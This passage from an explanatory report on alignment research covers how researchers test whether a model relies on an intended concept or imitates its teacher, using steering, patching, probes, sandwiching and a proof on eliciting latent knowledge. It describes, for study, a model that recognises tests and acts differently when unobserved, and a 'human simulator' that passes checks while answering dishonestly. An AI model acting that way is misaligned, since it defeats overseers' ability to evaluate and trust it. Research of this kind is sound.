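
A probe may find the intended concept even if the student's decisions don't depend on it. Researchers can test for this dependence by changing the student's activations and checking whether its verdict changes. In *steering*, they add a vector to the activations, and in *patching*, they replace some activations with those from another input.

Suppose researchers have found one direction in the student's activations for "dangerous" and another for "contains a listed function". They take 200 harmless programs that have no listed functions and that the student approves, then push the activations in each direction separately. If the push towards "dangerous" makes the student reject 150 programs, while the push towards "contains a listed function" and a random push of the same size each make it reject about 10, the student probably uses the concept of danger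 to decide. If the first two results are reversed, it probably uses the teacher's rule.

How much a direction influences a model's answers depends on how researchers find it. Mallen and colleagues compared directions from several kinds of probe and found that the average difference between activations on true and false examples influenced the answers far more than the directions from standard trained classifiers did. So a direction can predict the right answer well but have little effect on the model's answers. The honesty vectors that Dong and colleagues moved between models in 2024 passed a test of influence, since adding them changed the answers.

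The two directions in the example would be hard to separate if researchers derived them from ordinary programs. Most dangerous programs contain a listed function, so a vector for one feature would include much of the other. Disagreement cases would help here too, because each has only one of the two features. Pushing the model far along a direction can also put it in a state that no real input would produce, and its behaviour there may show little about how it normally decides.

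Jacob Steinhardt's *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026) describes a plan to automate such experiments by training an AI on the results of many programs that prompt, steer, patch or fine-tune a model and measure the effect. Running a program gives a reliable record of what the model did, so no human has to judge the training data. But the record doesn't show whether the model's decision was right, so someone still has to supply the standard for judging that.

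### What the tests can't settle

Mallen and colleagues say they could not run their experiment on questions that human experts struggle with, because they would have had no right answers to compare with. The other tests have the same limitation. Later events can show whether some labels were right, as when a program that the student called safe crashes a year later. This works less well for questions about what users would mind, where Yudkowsky expects AI concepts to differ most from ours.

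More behavioural tests can't fully make up for a lack of answers to check against. In an example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), an AI answers questions about the weather, and its developers have measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind but not of sunshine. A direct translator and a human simulator can both get full marks on everything the developers can check and still give different answers about the sun. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even if the feedback is never wrong. Developers who keep only the students that pass a behavioural test face the same problem, because both kinds of AI may pass. The theorem doesn't establish how likely each kind is, but it is a reason to combine behavioural tests with probes and interventions.

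*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to go beyond the available judges by training a model on examples with different levels of oversight, so that in use it acts as an ideal evaluator would want. But the model may extrapolate only to a judge slightly better than those available, an objection the Alignment Research Center raised to a similar proposal. Developers couldn't detect this without the ideal evaluator's answers.

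No experiment can fully reproduce a situation in which the experimenters are absent, but developers could record a student's real decisions and have people review a random sample later. Even if reviewers find no failures among 300 decisions, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million decisions.

If a student can recognise tests, its score may not apply to real work. Suppose it recognises 80% of the constructed disagreement cases as tests and follows the concept in all of those, but in only half of the rest. It would score 90%, yet might follow the concept in only half of real disagreement cases. One of Steinhardt's example programs gives a model the same tasks with and without a label that marks them as a safety evaluation, and compares the quality of its replies. A difference would be a warning sign, but finding none is weaker evidence, because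 the student may have recognised the unlabelled tasks as tests too.

Finally, an answer can't be marked right or wrong when the intended concept doesn't settle the case, as with the lump of jade. Researchers could have several experts judge each case independently, set aside those on which they still disagree after discussion, and check whether the student is less certain about these than about the rest. Canavan and colleagues tried something similar by mixing mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to be done. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and middling ones to the politics. They measured the share of variation in the scores that came from the mathematics, which would be 100% for a perfect method and 50% for one equally confident about both. No method without access to the right answers reached 60%.

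The table below gives the result that a strong form of each view predicts for a very capable student. The third view's predictions apply to concepts that have no close counterpart in the student or that leave new cases open.

| Test | The student already has the concept | The student predicts its teacher | The concept has no settled counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement cases | Sides with the concept | Sides with the teacher | Sides with either, in no pattern people would expect |
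| New cases where concept and teacher agree | Few departures | Few departures | Many departures, increasing as cases become stranger |
| Sandwiching | Agrees with the experts | Agrees with the non-experts | Experts disagree with one another in some cases |
| Students of rising capability | Side with the concept as often or more | Side with the teacher more after some point | Diverge first on concepts tied to human values |
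| Probes trained on easy true answers | Stay accurate on hard cases, as do the student's own answers | May switch to the teacher's verdict on hard cases | Several fit the easy cases and differ on the hard ones |
| Interventions | The concept's direction changes verdicts | The direction for the teacher's verdict changes them | No single direction has the expected effect throughout |
| Confidence in cases that experts can't settle | Low, if the student's concept has the same gaps | As high as the teacher's would be | High or low, with no right answer to check it against |
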